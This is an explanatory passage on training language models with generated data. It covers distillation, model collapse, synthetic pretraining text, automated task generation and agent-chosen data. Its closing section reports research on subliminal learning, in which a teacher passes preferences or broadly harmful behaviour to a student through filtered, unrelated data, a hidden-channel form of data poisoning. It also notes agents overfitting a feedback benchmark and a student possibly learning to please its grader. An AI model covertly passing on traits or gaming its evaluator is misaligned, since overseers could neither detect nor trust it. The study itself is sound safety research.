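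Lambert explains this with a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues on imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. If the learner errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert would reach, its total errors over L steps can grow in proportion to εL². Suppose a student makes a mistake once in 10,000 tokens and never recovers, so that every later token is also wrong. A 1,000-token answer will contain about 48 wrong tokens on average, and a 2,000-token answer about 187, nearly four times as many. If the student recovered at once, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

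To fix this, Ross and colleagues let the learner act and had the expert label what the learner should have done in each situation it reached. This reduces the growth to order εL, provided the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

The analysis applies to language models only by analogy. It counts each step as right or wrong, whereas a language model's loss compares probabilities, and many different tokens can continue an answer well. The L² figure is also a worst case. A model that writes "9 is within the range" may correct itself in the next sentence, as reasoning models often do. The analysis gives a good reason to train students on their own text, but it can't predict how much they will gain.

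### Letting the student write

On-policy distillation applies Ross and colleagues' remedy to language models, with the teacher as the expert. The training signal for each token the student writes is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student writes "below", the signal is log(0.90) − log(0.60) = +0.41, and training makes that token more probable. If it writes "within", the signal is log(0.02) − log(0.30) = −2.71, and training makes that token much less probable. The student would write "below" 60 per cent of the time, "within" 30 per cent and something else 10 per cent, so the average signal is −0.59, which is the negative of the reverse KL. Raising this average therefore lowers the reverse KL. To compute the signal, the developer needs the teacher's probability only for the token the student chose.

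The signal can replace GRPO's advantage, which is the same for every token in an answer. The good sentences in a poor answer then need not lose probability along with the rest.

Which model writes the text and which divergence to minimise are separate choices. Agarwal and colleagues had the student write the text but often used forward KL, which requires the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. With students of 77 million to 800 million parameters, their on-policy method's gains over the starting model were 2.1 times those of earlier distillation methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic.

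The method became popular after Thinking Machines, an American AI company, published *On-Policy Distillation* in October 2025. In one of its examples, a small Qwen model answers a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the model treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher, a much larger Qwen model, gave low scores to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It did not give a low score to the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it.

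Thinking Machines also quotes a comparison by the Qwen team. From the same starting model, reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours of GPU time and reached 67.6 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. On-policy distillation took 1,800 hours and reached 74.4 per cent. A score for each token carries far more information than one score for each answer, which probably explains much of the saving. But the comparison favours distillation because it leaves out the cost of training the teacher, which must already be able to solve the problems.

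### What token scores miss

Thinking Machines calls the reverse KL "unhackable", in the sense that a student with a low KL always writes text that the teacher assigns high probability. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that weakens this claim, in which the student wrote the same passage over and over. Repetition is easy to predict once it has started, so the teacher gave the repeated tokens high probabilities and the scores hardly discouraged the repetition.

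Part of the cause is a shortcut in the training rule. Minimising the reverse KL over a whole answer requires each token's update to count the signals of later tokens as well as its own, because an early choice affects everything after it. Most developers count only the token's own signal. Fu and colleagues show that this shortcut biases the updates but makes them much less noisy. In the worst case, the variance grows as the square of the answer's length under the shortcut and as the fourth power without it. Thinking Machines tried counting later tokens and saw no improvement.

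Fu and colleagues proposed comparing the student and teacher over the teacher's most probable tokens, instead of only on the token the student generated. On five mathematics tests, the single-token method raised a student's average from 28.2 to 36.4, and theirs raised it to 41.7. The teacher scored 56.0. However, the single-token method reached 40.7 once the team ignored special tokens that the two models used differently, such as the markers for the end of an answer. This much simpler fix therefore achieved most of the new method's gain over the single-token method.

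A more basic difficulty arises when the student has already made a mistake. If it has written "A ferritin of 9 is within the normal range, so", the teacher may well give a high probability to "no treatment is needed", because that follows from the sentence so far. Training would then reinforce a wrong answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) by training a 1.7-billion-parameter student only on problems it often got wrong. The student's probabilities moved closer to the teacher's, but its accuracy did not improve and usually fell. The same training code raised another small model's accuracy on easier problems from 43.6 to 48.2 per cent.

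The result fits the explanation, but the evidence is limited. The main test had only 30 questions, and the untrained student's score ranged from 40.0 to 46.7 per cent across repeated runs. Yang and colleagues put more weight on accuracy falling in all eight of the set-ups they counted, which would happen by chance less than once in 100 times if the set-ups were independent. But the set-ups shared models and data, and the team left out another that showed a gain, which it attributed to recovery from earlier damage. The successful control also used a different student and easier problems, so the experiment does not show that the student's mistakes were the cause.

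### Merging many teachers

When DeepSeek merged its specialists into V4, it used more than ten teachers, and the merging entirely replaced an earlier stage of mixed reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the objective as

loss = sum over specialists i of w_i × KL(student ‖ specialist i)

where w_i is the weight for specialist i and the KL is the reverse version. If the weights were the same for every prompt, the student would learn a compromise. Suppose a medical specialist gives "below" a probability of 0.9, a coding specialist gives it 0.3, and the two have equal weights. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are proportional to the geometric mean of the specialists', which puts "below" at about 0.66. The coding specialist would have made the medical answer worse.

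DeepSeek intends the student to follow the specialist that suits the task, such as the mathematics specialist for a mathematics problem. Lambert makes this explicit by writing each specialist's weight as a function of the prompt. Merging then resembles sending each question to the right teacher, and the student can keep every specialist's skill as long as it has the capacity for all of them.

DeepSeek also computes the KL over the full vocabulary, because it found that using only the sampled token produced noisy updates and often made training unstable. In the ferritin example, the noise comes from variation between draws. The sampled-token signal averages −0.59, but it is +0.41 on most draws and −2.71 on many others, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The full-vocabulary calculation gives 0.59 every time for the same starting text.

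It also requires much more memory, since the vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens and every specialist assigns a probability to each of them at each position. DeepSeek avoids storing all these numbers by saving each specialist's internal state just before the final layer and recalculating the probabilities as needed during training.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, compared the full-vocabulary and sampled-token versions on a model with 4 billion parameters. With the full-vocabulary version, the model solved 84.1 per cent of AIME 2025 problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 82.1 per cent for the sampled-token version. On a second competition, the scores were 60.0 and 57.3. The differences favour DeepSeek's choice, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the two-point difference there amounts to less than one problem.

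### A teacher that has seen the answer

A laboratory with the strongest model in a field has no better model to use as a teacher. Zhao and colleagues' main proposal was to use the same model as both student and teacher, and to give the teacher a reference solution as a hint. The student is given only the problem and writes an answer. The teacher is told to solve the problem in its own way, but it writes nothing itself and only assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in the student's answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Cursor used a related method, with hints about specific mistakes, to train its coding model Composer 2.5.

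On four sets of competition problems, Zhao and colleagues used self-distillation to raise an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 50.0 to 52.2, compared with 51.3 for GRPO. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, GRPO did slightly better. The researchers chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on the same tests, so differences of less than a point mean little. The saving in computation is more convincing. The self-distilled model wrote one answer of up to 1,024 tokens for each problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,384.

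Hints can also cause harm, because the student has to imitate a teacher that has information the student lacks. Suppose half of the patients with a ferritin of 9 have heavy periods and half have coeliac disease, and the hint reveals which. The teacher gives the right cause a probability of 0.9. The student cannot tell the patients apart, so it minimises forward KL by giving each cause 0.5. Neither more training nor a larger student can remove the remaining KL of 0.37. *DemoPSD* (2026) reports a proof of this for a related method, SDPO. Once the student has learned what it can, the remaining updates mostly reflect the hints, and the student may start linking details of the question to answers they don't support. In practice, SDPO's results peaked early and then declined.

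The problem should be smaller in mathematics, where the question determines the answer, but even there a teacher given the answer is less likely to express doubt or check its work. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that richer hints made a model's reasoning shorter, with fewer words expressing uncertainty. A student that copies this style may stop checking its work on problems where checking is needed.

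*Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) tested whether a stronger teacher avoids the problem, with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The student improved whether or not the teacher was given hints, but it was less accurate and reasoned more briefly when the teacher had seen the solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, cites relative losses of up to 17 per cent in reasoning models and attributes them to the kind of hint, not to self-distillation itself. A worked solution gives the teacher the final answer from the start, whereas an error message from a failed program reveals much less and so may be a safer hint.

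### Repeated training on a model's own output

Fine-tuning a model on its own answers, without a hint or a better teacher, can make it worse rather than leave it unchanged. Thinking Machines had Qwen3-32B answer a set of chat prompts, then fine-tuned the same model on those answers. At every practical learning rate, the model became worse at following instructions. The company suggests that each batch of answers differs slightly from the model's true probabilities by chance, so training on it changes the model a little, and the fixed answers then no longer match what the model would write.

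A simple statistical example shows how such random errors can build up. Take a quantity with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, such as adult height. Draw n values, calculate their mean and variance, and use these to define a new bell curve. Then draw n values from the new curve, discard the old ones and repeat. The values in a sample lie closer, on average, to their own mean than to the true one, so the sample's variance tends to be slightly too small. The expected variance after t rounds is

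original variance × (1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 100, each round removes on average 1 per cent of the remaining variance, so about 37 per cent of the original variance is left after 100 rounds.

Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance the same in every round. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run. Each round multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1, and a fall of 20 per cent followed by a rise of 20 per cent leaves only 96 per cent. A few runs with very large variance keep the average up. In a typical run with n = 100, about 36 per cent of the variance remains after 100 rounds. The mean also drifts further and further from its true value.

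Shumailov and colleagues call this process model collapse. They distinguish an early stage, in which the model loses rare cases, from a late one, in which its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. Rare cases disappear first because a sample can easily miss them. If one answer in 1,000 mentions an unusual cause of low ferritin, a round of 500 answers has a 61 per cent chance of leaving it out. In their simplest model, which copies the frequencies in its data exactly, a cause that has been left out can never return. Besides this sampling error, they list errors from imperfect training and from models too simple to fit the data.

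They also fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, and trained the next model on that. They repeated this for nine generations and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points from about 34. When each generation's training also included a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance declined only slightly. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so probably reduced variety further in each round.

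### What changes when the real data stays

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers keep their old data, and studied what happens if each round adds synthetic data to everything collected so far. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, later worked this out for the bell curve. In round k, the new values make up only 1/k of the data, and the expected loss of variance falls from 1/n to 1/(k²n). These losses shrink so quickly that their total is limited. The two cases compare as follows for n = 100.

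| Rounds | Variance left if new data replaces old | Variance left if data accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 98.4% |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each dataset replaces the last, the error after 100 rounds is 100 times that of the first round. If the developer keeps all the data, including the original real data, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times the first round's. If the developer discards the real data but generates a larger synthetic dataset each round, the error grows more slowly, with the logarithm of the number of rounds. It reaches about five times the first round's after 100 rounds and has no upper limit.

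Small language models behaved as the theory predicts. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. The error rose when each new dataset replaced the last, and stayed level or fell when each was added to the earlier ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment tested whether models keep the variety of an original dataset that may itself have been less varied than human writing.

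The two sides also define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided if the average error stays within a limit. Shumailov and colleagues include the loss of rare cases, which may hardly affect an average. In an experiment with images of faces, accumulating data greatly slowed the rise in error, but later models stopped producing details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues would count this as avoiding collapse, although it is early collapse under the broader definition.

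### Selection by a verifier

Neither theory includes a step for rejecting bad outputs, though most developers do reject them. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's answers to a set of questions are right. A verifier, such as a test, an answer key or a model judge, accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it accepts 54 right and 12 wrong, so 82 per cent of the selected answers are right. If the next model reproduces that distribution and the developer selects again, the share rises to 93 per cent. The data improves in each round, despite the verifier's many mistakes, because the verifier is three times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one.

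Lambert cites a 2024 paper by Feng and colleagues as evidence that selected synthetic data can work at scale. They studied simple classifiers and found that an imperfect verifier can be enough to prevent collapse, as this calculation suggests.

The same calculation shows how selection can fail. If a model judge treats a ferritin of 9 as normal, it might accept 30 per cent of the right answers and 90 per cent of the wrong ones. The share of right answers would then fall from 60 to 33 per cent in one round. This can happen even if the judge's overall accuracy is good, because it may be reliable on most subjects and consistently wrong on one.

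Selection also does little to protect variety: a verifier can keep a model accurate while its answers become more and more alike. Each round multiplies an answer's share of the data by its chance of acceptance, and these factors compound. Suppose two explanations of the ferritin result are equally good and equally common, but the verifier accepts one 95 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent. After 50 rounds, the first would be about 15 times as common as the second.

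### Which assumptions match practice

Accumulating data describes pretraining better than replacing all of it in each round. Developers generally keep their older web text, and Meta trained the first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion. But no developer can keep training on an ever-growing dataset forever, so Kazdan and colleagues tested a fixed budget, in which each model trains on a random sample of everything collected so far. The error was higher than with full accumulation, but it usually levelled off.

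Post-training is closer to replacement, as with the model-written answers used to fine-tune Olmo 3 and K2. But developers run only a few such rounds, filter the answers, and often start again from a new base model trained mainly on human text. In the bell-curve example with n = 100, five rounds of replacement leave 95 per cent of the variance. For a rare subject, the relevant n is the number of examples on that subject, which may be tiny even in a dataset of millions. With n = 10, five rounds leave only 59 per cent.

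Lambert calls model collapse "an outdated worry", because developers mix in human data, use several teachers, remove duplicates and filter for quality. The theory supports this view for average performance, which most benchmarks measure, but less so for rare facts and unusual styles. Using several teachers also helps less if they learned from one another's outputs.

On-policy distillation is best suited to a laboratory that trains both the teacher and the student. It works most directly when the two models divide text into the same tokens, and the student should already write reasonable answers. DeepSeek could meet both conditions because it trained both the specialists and the student. A company that collects answers from a rival's chatbot usually gets only the text. It can fine-tune its student on that text to minimise the forward KL, but it can't score the student's own answers token by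 token without the rival model's probabilities for those tokens.

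## Training experiments with generated text and tasks

Model collapse is a risk of repeated rounds of training, but a developer planning a single run first needs to know whether generated text will help and how much of it to include. Researchers test this by training several models in the same way on different data, both with pretraining text and with the tasks that developers use in post-training. Other experiments test whether a model trained on another model's output also picks up traits of that model that no reader could find in the text.

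### Rewriting a document or writing from memory

There are two main ways to generate pretraining text. In rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing document, usually a web page, in another form. In textbook-style generation, a model receives only a topic, some keywords or an outline, and writes new text from what it learned in training. Suppose a hospital leaflet gives the lower limit for ferritin as 15. A model that rephrases the leaflet as questions and answers can copy that figure. A model that writes a chapter on iron for nursing students has to supply the figure itself, and if it has learned a wrong one, a model trained on the chapter will learn it too.

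Textbook-style generation became prominent first. Microsoft's phi models, from 2023, had fewer than 2 billion parameters and were trained on a mixture of generated and web text. *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) reports that they outperformed models up to ten times larger. Cosmopedia, an open dataset from 2024, contains more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories generated with the same approach. But *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) notes that Microsoft's report on a later phi model acknowledged limited factual grounding and a higher risk of made-up statements. In 2024, a method called WRAP instead used smaller models to rephrase web pages, and by 2025 rephrasing had become more common than textbook-style generation.

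Moonshot compared rephrasing with repetition while developing K2. A model split each long article into segments, rewrote them in order with the earlier text in view, and joined the results. A further check compared the meaning of each rewritten passage with the original. Moonshot then trained an early checkpoint of K2 on encyclopedia text in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. *Kimi K2* gives these results:

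| Training text | Passes through the text | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.94% |

Most of the gain came with the first rewriting, even though the model read that one version ten times, so variety of wording explains only part of the gain. The rewritten text may have been clearer than the original, or the rewriter may have added facts that passed the check. Moonshot gives no margin of error. It also rephrased its other large collections at most twice, so K2's training involved much less rewriting than the best condition in the test.

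### How much generated text to include

Kang and colleagues ran a far larger experiment, training more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of text. In the main comparison, one 7-billion-parameter model wrote all the generated text. It rewrote web pages either in clear, encyclopedia-like prose or as questions and answers, and it wrote new textbook chapters from keywords. The team mixed each kind with ordinary web text and measured the trained models' loss on 15 unseen collections of English text. The results for 1-billion-parameter models, relative to training on web text alone, were as follows:

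| Generated text | 33% of the mixture | 67% of the mixture | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages in clear prose | Better | Better | No clear gain |
| Web pages as questions and answers | Better | Better | No clear gain |
| New textbook chapters | Better after about 20 billion tokens | Worse | Much worse |

With a third of rephrased text, a model needed five to ten times less data to reach the same loss as a model trained on web text alone, at least in the larger runs. That sounds like an enormous improvement, but it partly reflects how slowly loss falls as data grows. The team fitted the loss with this formula:

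loss = B / D^β + E

D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and B and β are constants that depend on the mixture. As an invented example, suppose β is 0.3, E is 2.50 and the loss is 2.70. Ten times as much data halves the first term, B/D^β, from 0.20 to 0.10, so the loss falls to 2.60. A tenfold saving in data can therefore correspond to a difference in loss of less than 4 per cent. This saving does not include the computing needed to generate the text.

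The team trained about 400 more models to find the best share. For clear prose, the best share was consistently around 30 per cent. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50 to 30 per cent as the models and datasets grew. For textbooks, it was often under 5 per cent in the smaller runs and rose with scale. The team tested shares of 20 and 50 per cent but nothing in between, so 30 per cent is a rough estimate, though it fits the good results at 33 per cent in the main comparison.

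Kang and colleagues interpret the poor results with textbooks as what theories of model collapse predict, and the good results with rephrased text as evidence against the stronger versions of those theories. Both results come from a single round of training, so they provide little evidence about what happens over many rounds. A simpler explanation for the textbook result is that the test collections contain many kinds of writing, and a model trained mostly on textbook chapters has seen little of the others. Mixing in web text would fix that whether or not the chapters had lost any rare knowledge.

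The benefit may also shrink in larger models. The team fitted a similar formula for model size, using models of up to 2 billion parameters, and it predicted the loss of 3-billion-parameter models to within 0.3 per cent. For much larger models, the formula predicts that web text will work better than purely rephrased text, and that a 33 per cent share of rephrased text will work better than 67 per cent. But going from 3 billion parameters to the size of K2 is a very long extrapolation.

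### What rewriting adds

Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text as their baseline, so some of the gain might come from cleaning up bad pages, and a developer could remove those pages more cheaply. The experiments by Maini and colleagues help separate this effect from the benefit of the generated text itself. The team works for DatologyAI, which sells data curation, and BeyondWeb is the company's own method for rephrasing web pages into several formats, including questions and answers and more instructive prose.

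In the main comparison, 60 per cent of the training text came from RedPajama, a lightly filtered collection of web pages, and 40 per cent from one of four generated datasets. The team trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, and models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens each. The table gives average accuracy on 14 benchmarks.

| Generated text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
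|---|---|---|---|
| None (RedPajama only) | 50.7% | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| WRAP: questions and answers | 52.5% | 55.3% | 58.4% |
| Cosmopedia: textbooks, blog posts and stories | 52.2% | 55.8% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-Synth: varied rewriting of selected pages | 54.3% | 58.8% | 61.1% |
| BeyondWeb | 57.4% | 60.8% | 63.7% |

All four datasets helped, including the textbooks. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that a minority share of textbook-style text can be useful. The size of each gain is harder to interpret. Cosmopedia has only about 27 billion tokens, so the smallest model must have trained on it about 15 times. BeyondWeb rewrote pages that DatologyAI had selected for quality, while the WRAP text came from ordinary RedPajama pages, so the difference between their gains reflects the choice of pages as well as the rewriting.

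Smaller tests with 1-billion-parameter models control for this better. Each model was trained on 20 billion tokens, half of which were the same high-quality web text. The average score was 45.6 per cent when the other half was low-quality web text and 48.6 per cent when it was a rewritten version of low-quality web text. When the other half was a rewrite of the high-quality text, the score was 49.2 per cent, compared with 45.5 per cent when the high-quality text was repeated. Rewriting therefore helped even when the original text was already good and no new documents were added.

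Some of this gain may come from packing more information into each token. When the generated half consisted of short summaries, the model scored 46.7, close to the 47.1 for Cosmopedia. In a related test, training on model-written continuations of documents instead of rewrites produced a score of only 46.2, the same as fresh web text. The team notes that even this result overstates the method's value, because the model that wrote the continuations had learned from far more than 20 billion tokens and could add knowledge from elsewhere.

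A large generator seems unnecessary for rephrasing. In Maini and colleagues' tests, models trained on text from Llama generators with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters scored 47.3, 48.8 and 49.2, respectively. Kang and colleagues found a clearer advantage for 8 billion parameters over 3 billion, but no further gain at 70 billion, and the largest model's rewrites in clear prose gave consistently worse results than the 8-billion model's. A generator's own benchmark score was also a poor guide to the usefulness of its text. Of the four models of different makes that Maini and colleagues tried, the lowest-scoring one produced the most useful text. These results may not apply to generating textbooks, where the generator has to supply the facts instead of taking them from a source text.

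Variety mattered more as training went on. In the long runs, the advantage from question-and-answer text levelled off, while that from BeyondWeb's mixture of formats kept growing in the 8-billion-parameter model. This fits a modest result from the same team, in which raising the share of human conversation in web text from under 4 per cent to 20 per cent improved scores by 0.8 points, and raising it further to 50 per cent added only 0.1.

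Benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of this kind of progress. Most of the tests are multiple-choice, and a model trained on millions of generated questions and answers may just be more familiar with the format. A generator may also have been trained on benchmark questions and can reproduce them in new words, which a search for exact copies would miss. Kang and colleagues' loss measure avoids the format problem, but it measures how well a model predicts human text, which isn't quite what users want from an assistant. Neither study tested whether the advantage lasted through post-training.

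### Writing tasks at the right difficulty

Task difficulty matters a great deal in reinforcement learning, because GRPO learns only from differences between attempts at the same task. A model writing questions can't directly tell which ones will be too easy or impossible for another model. In *Autodata*, a Meta project, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) built a system that tests the questions by having the other model attempt them.

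One model, the challenger, reads a source document and writes a question, a reference answer and a rubric. A verifier checks that the question is sound, that the rubric covers it and that the accompanying text doesn't give the answer away. A weak solver and a strong solver then each try the question several times, and a judge scores their answers. If the question fails, a coordinating agent sends the challenger the reasons, and the challenger writes a new question.

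In a hypothetical example, the challenger generates questions from a paper on iron deficiency. Its first question might be what a low ferritin result means, which both solvers can explain. After that feedback, it might generate a question about whether a ferritin of 60 rules out iron deficiency in a patient with active rheumatoid arthritis. The correct answer is no, because inflammation raises ferritin. A weak solver that only compares 60 with the normal range will get this wrong, so it can learn from the question.

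The first experiment used computer science papers as the documents. Kimi K2.6 wrote and judged the questions, the weak solver was Qwen3.5-4B, and the strong solver was a 397-billion-parameter model from the same family. The system accepted a question only if the strong solver averaged at least 0.65 on the rubric, the weak one scored below 0.5, and the gap was at least 0.20. Each accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average, and 80 per cent of the failed rounds produced a question that was too easy. More than 10,000 papers yielded 2,800 accepted questions, and a final quality check left 1,300.

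The team compared these with questions from a simpler method, CoT Self-Instruct, in which the model reasons about a document and then writes a question without testing it on solvers. The weak solver scored 0.68 on those questions and the strong one 0.70, so they barely distinguished the two. The team then trained the 4-billion-parameter model on equal numbers of questions from each method. It did this in three fields, with these results:

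| Field | Questions from each method | Test | Before training | Simple generation | Autodata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science research | 1,300 | 100 held-out Autodata questions | 0.366 | 0.500 | 0.632 |
| Law | 2,800 | PRBench-Legal, graded by GPT-5 | 0.280 | 0.377 | 0.441 |
| Mathematics and physics | 9,000 | Principia benchmark | 0.504 | 0.511 | 0.515 |

The computer science result is the largest, but its evaluation is the least independent. Kimi K2.6 wrote the questions and rubrics, gave the rewards during training and graded the test, so the trained model may partly have learned to give answers that Kimi K2.6 scores highly. Training on the Autodata questions also led to a higher score on the simpler method's own test questions, 0.774 against 0.727, but Kimi K2.6 graded those answers too.

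The legal result is better evidence, because other people wrote the benchmark and GPT-5 graded the answers. The small model beat the 397-billion-parameter solver, which scored 0.404 without this training. In law, by contrast with computer science, the simple method's questions were so hard that the weak solver averaged 0.16 and often scored zero on every attempt. Autodata made them easier, which raised the average to 0.28 and increased the spread between attempts from 7.9 to 12.6 points. For law, a judge decided case by case whether a question suited GRPO, because the fixed thresholds used for computer science would have accepted most of the overly hard questions.

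In mathematics and physics, Autodata beat simple generation by only 0.4 percentage points on the outside benchmark. Training on both sets together, with twice as many questions, did no better than training on Autodata alone. Kulikov and colleagues report that the trained model ran out of room for its reasoning in 4 per cent of cases instead of 24, and that about half of the accuracy gain came from shorter reasoning.

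These comparisons used equal numbers of questions but unequal amounts of computing, because Autodata discards most of what it writes. They also do not show whether the feedback loop matters or only the selection. A useful third condition would generate a large batch of questions by a simple method, apply the difficulty test, and keep the ones that passed. If that worked as well, a developer could do without the coordinating agent.

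The team then let another agent rewrite the instructions for the whole process. Over 233 attempts, the share of questions that passed the difficulty test rose from 62 to 80 per cent, though this does not measure the performance of a model trained on them. One change removed negative points from the rubrics, because they often penalised good answers by mistake.

### Agents that choose the data

Other systems decide how to use existing text without changing it. Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for this. In one task, the agents chose 384 worked solutions from a fixed pool of 3,840 to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for mathematics. They proposed a selection rule, saw how the trained model scored on AIME 2024, and used the result to plan the next rule. The model, training method and number of examples stayed the same, and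 the agents never saw the results on the other tests.

The rule with the best AIME 2024 score favoured direct solutions with little repetition. On AIME 2025, which the agents had not used, the resulting model solved 14 of the 30 problems (46.7 per cent) at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 10 (33.3 per cent) after training on a random selection. The average share of correct attempts differed less, at 14.9 and 11.2 per cent. Across four unseen tests, the gains in these two measures were 5.9 and 1.7 percentage points.

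When three sets of agents worked in parallel, their average AIME 2024 score kept rising late in the search, from 47.8 to 54.4 per cent, while the score on the unseen AIME 2025 problems fell from a peak of 46.7 to 41.1 per cent. The agents had apparently begun to find rules that suited the particular AIME 2024 problems they were using for feedback. Without the unseen test, a developer tracking the AIME 2024 score would have seen only steady progress. Any process that repeatedly adjusts training data to improve a score, including Autodata's loop, carries the same risk.

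Ding and colleagues also had agents design rewards and choose the order of training problems for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, with mixed results. The parallel agents' best reward design raised the share of problems solved at least once but slightly lowered the average share of correct attempts. The baseline in all these tasks was a generic choice, such as random selection, so the experiment does not show how the agents compare with a skilled engineer.

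### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that generated data can pass one model's traits to another even when a person reading the data could not detect them. They named this effect subliminal learning. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on what remained, without the instruction about owls. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Cloud and colleagues also found that a teacher with broadly harmful behaviour could pass it on through numbers.

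Gisler and colleagues tested the effect in ordinary prose, with GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. A teacher told to love dolphins paraphrased sentences about unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A separate judge discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words connected with the animal. The team trained one student on these paraphrases and a control student on paraphrases from a teacher with no such instruction. After 10,000 examples, the first student chose dolphins 19 points more often than the control. The effect was 11 points for eagles, under 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

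The team then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults about dolphins. The student still chose dolphins 18 points more often than a control student trained on neutral paraphrases of the same insults. Frequent mention of dolphins can't explain this, because both students were trained on text about them. A second judge and the researchers found that the teacher had softened the insult in fewer than 1 in 200 of the accepted paraphrases.

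### Why the student needs the same starting model

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. As a language model reads text, it represents its state at each point as a long list of numbers. An instruction to love owls shifts these numbers in a fairly constant direction:

teacher's shift = average state with the instruction − average state with a neutral instruction

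The shift makes "owl" a more likely answer to a question about animals. It also slightly changes the probabilities of digits in a list of numbers, for no meaningful reason. A student that starts from the same model can reproduce those digit probabilities by learning the same shift, which also gives it the preference for owls. In a different model, the same pattern of digits would correspond to a different shift.

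Several tests support this account. When Blank and colleagues cancelled the shift in the teacher while it was writing, the student picked up almost none of the preference. When they added the shift to a model with no instruction, a student trained on its numbers picked up the preference. For the four animals where adding the shift did not change a model's stated favourite, training on numbers did not change it either. Related work traces the signal to the few positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that five tokens in each sequence of its data carried about 70 per cent of the difference between a biased and a neutral teacher.

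In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can pick up a skill from another model's unrelated answers when the two don't share a starting model. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, had it answer unrelated questions, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers. The copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27 to 44 per cent, while a control trained on the original model's answers stayed at 27. When the student was a model from another developer, Nvidia's Nemotron, accuracy remained at about 9.5 per cent, although the same student could learn the skill through direct training, which brought it to 81 per cent.

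The condition may have exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which preferences passed between different models when the questions covered many subjects. Gisler and colleagues object that the answers in an earlier version of that work still contained traces of the trait's meaning. If so, the student may have learned from ordinary hints in the text.

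### How far the effect extends

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a restricted correction to them. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the rank and found that preferences transferred best at middle values, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. The preferences did not transfer when the team trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues likewise saw subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

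The effect also depended on context. Nief and colleagues trained one student model on numbers under Qwen's usual opening instruction, which gives the model's name and maker. The student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers about favourite animals with that instruction and 13 per cent without it, close to the 9 per cent before training. A company that trains all of a model's weights and uses many different instructions may therefore see little of this effect. Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public.

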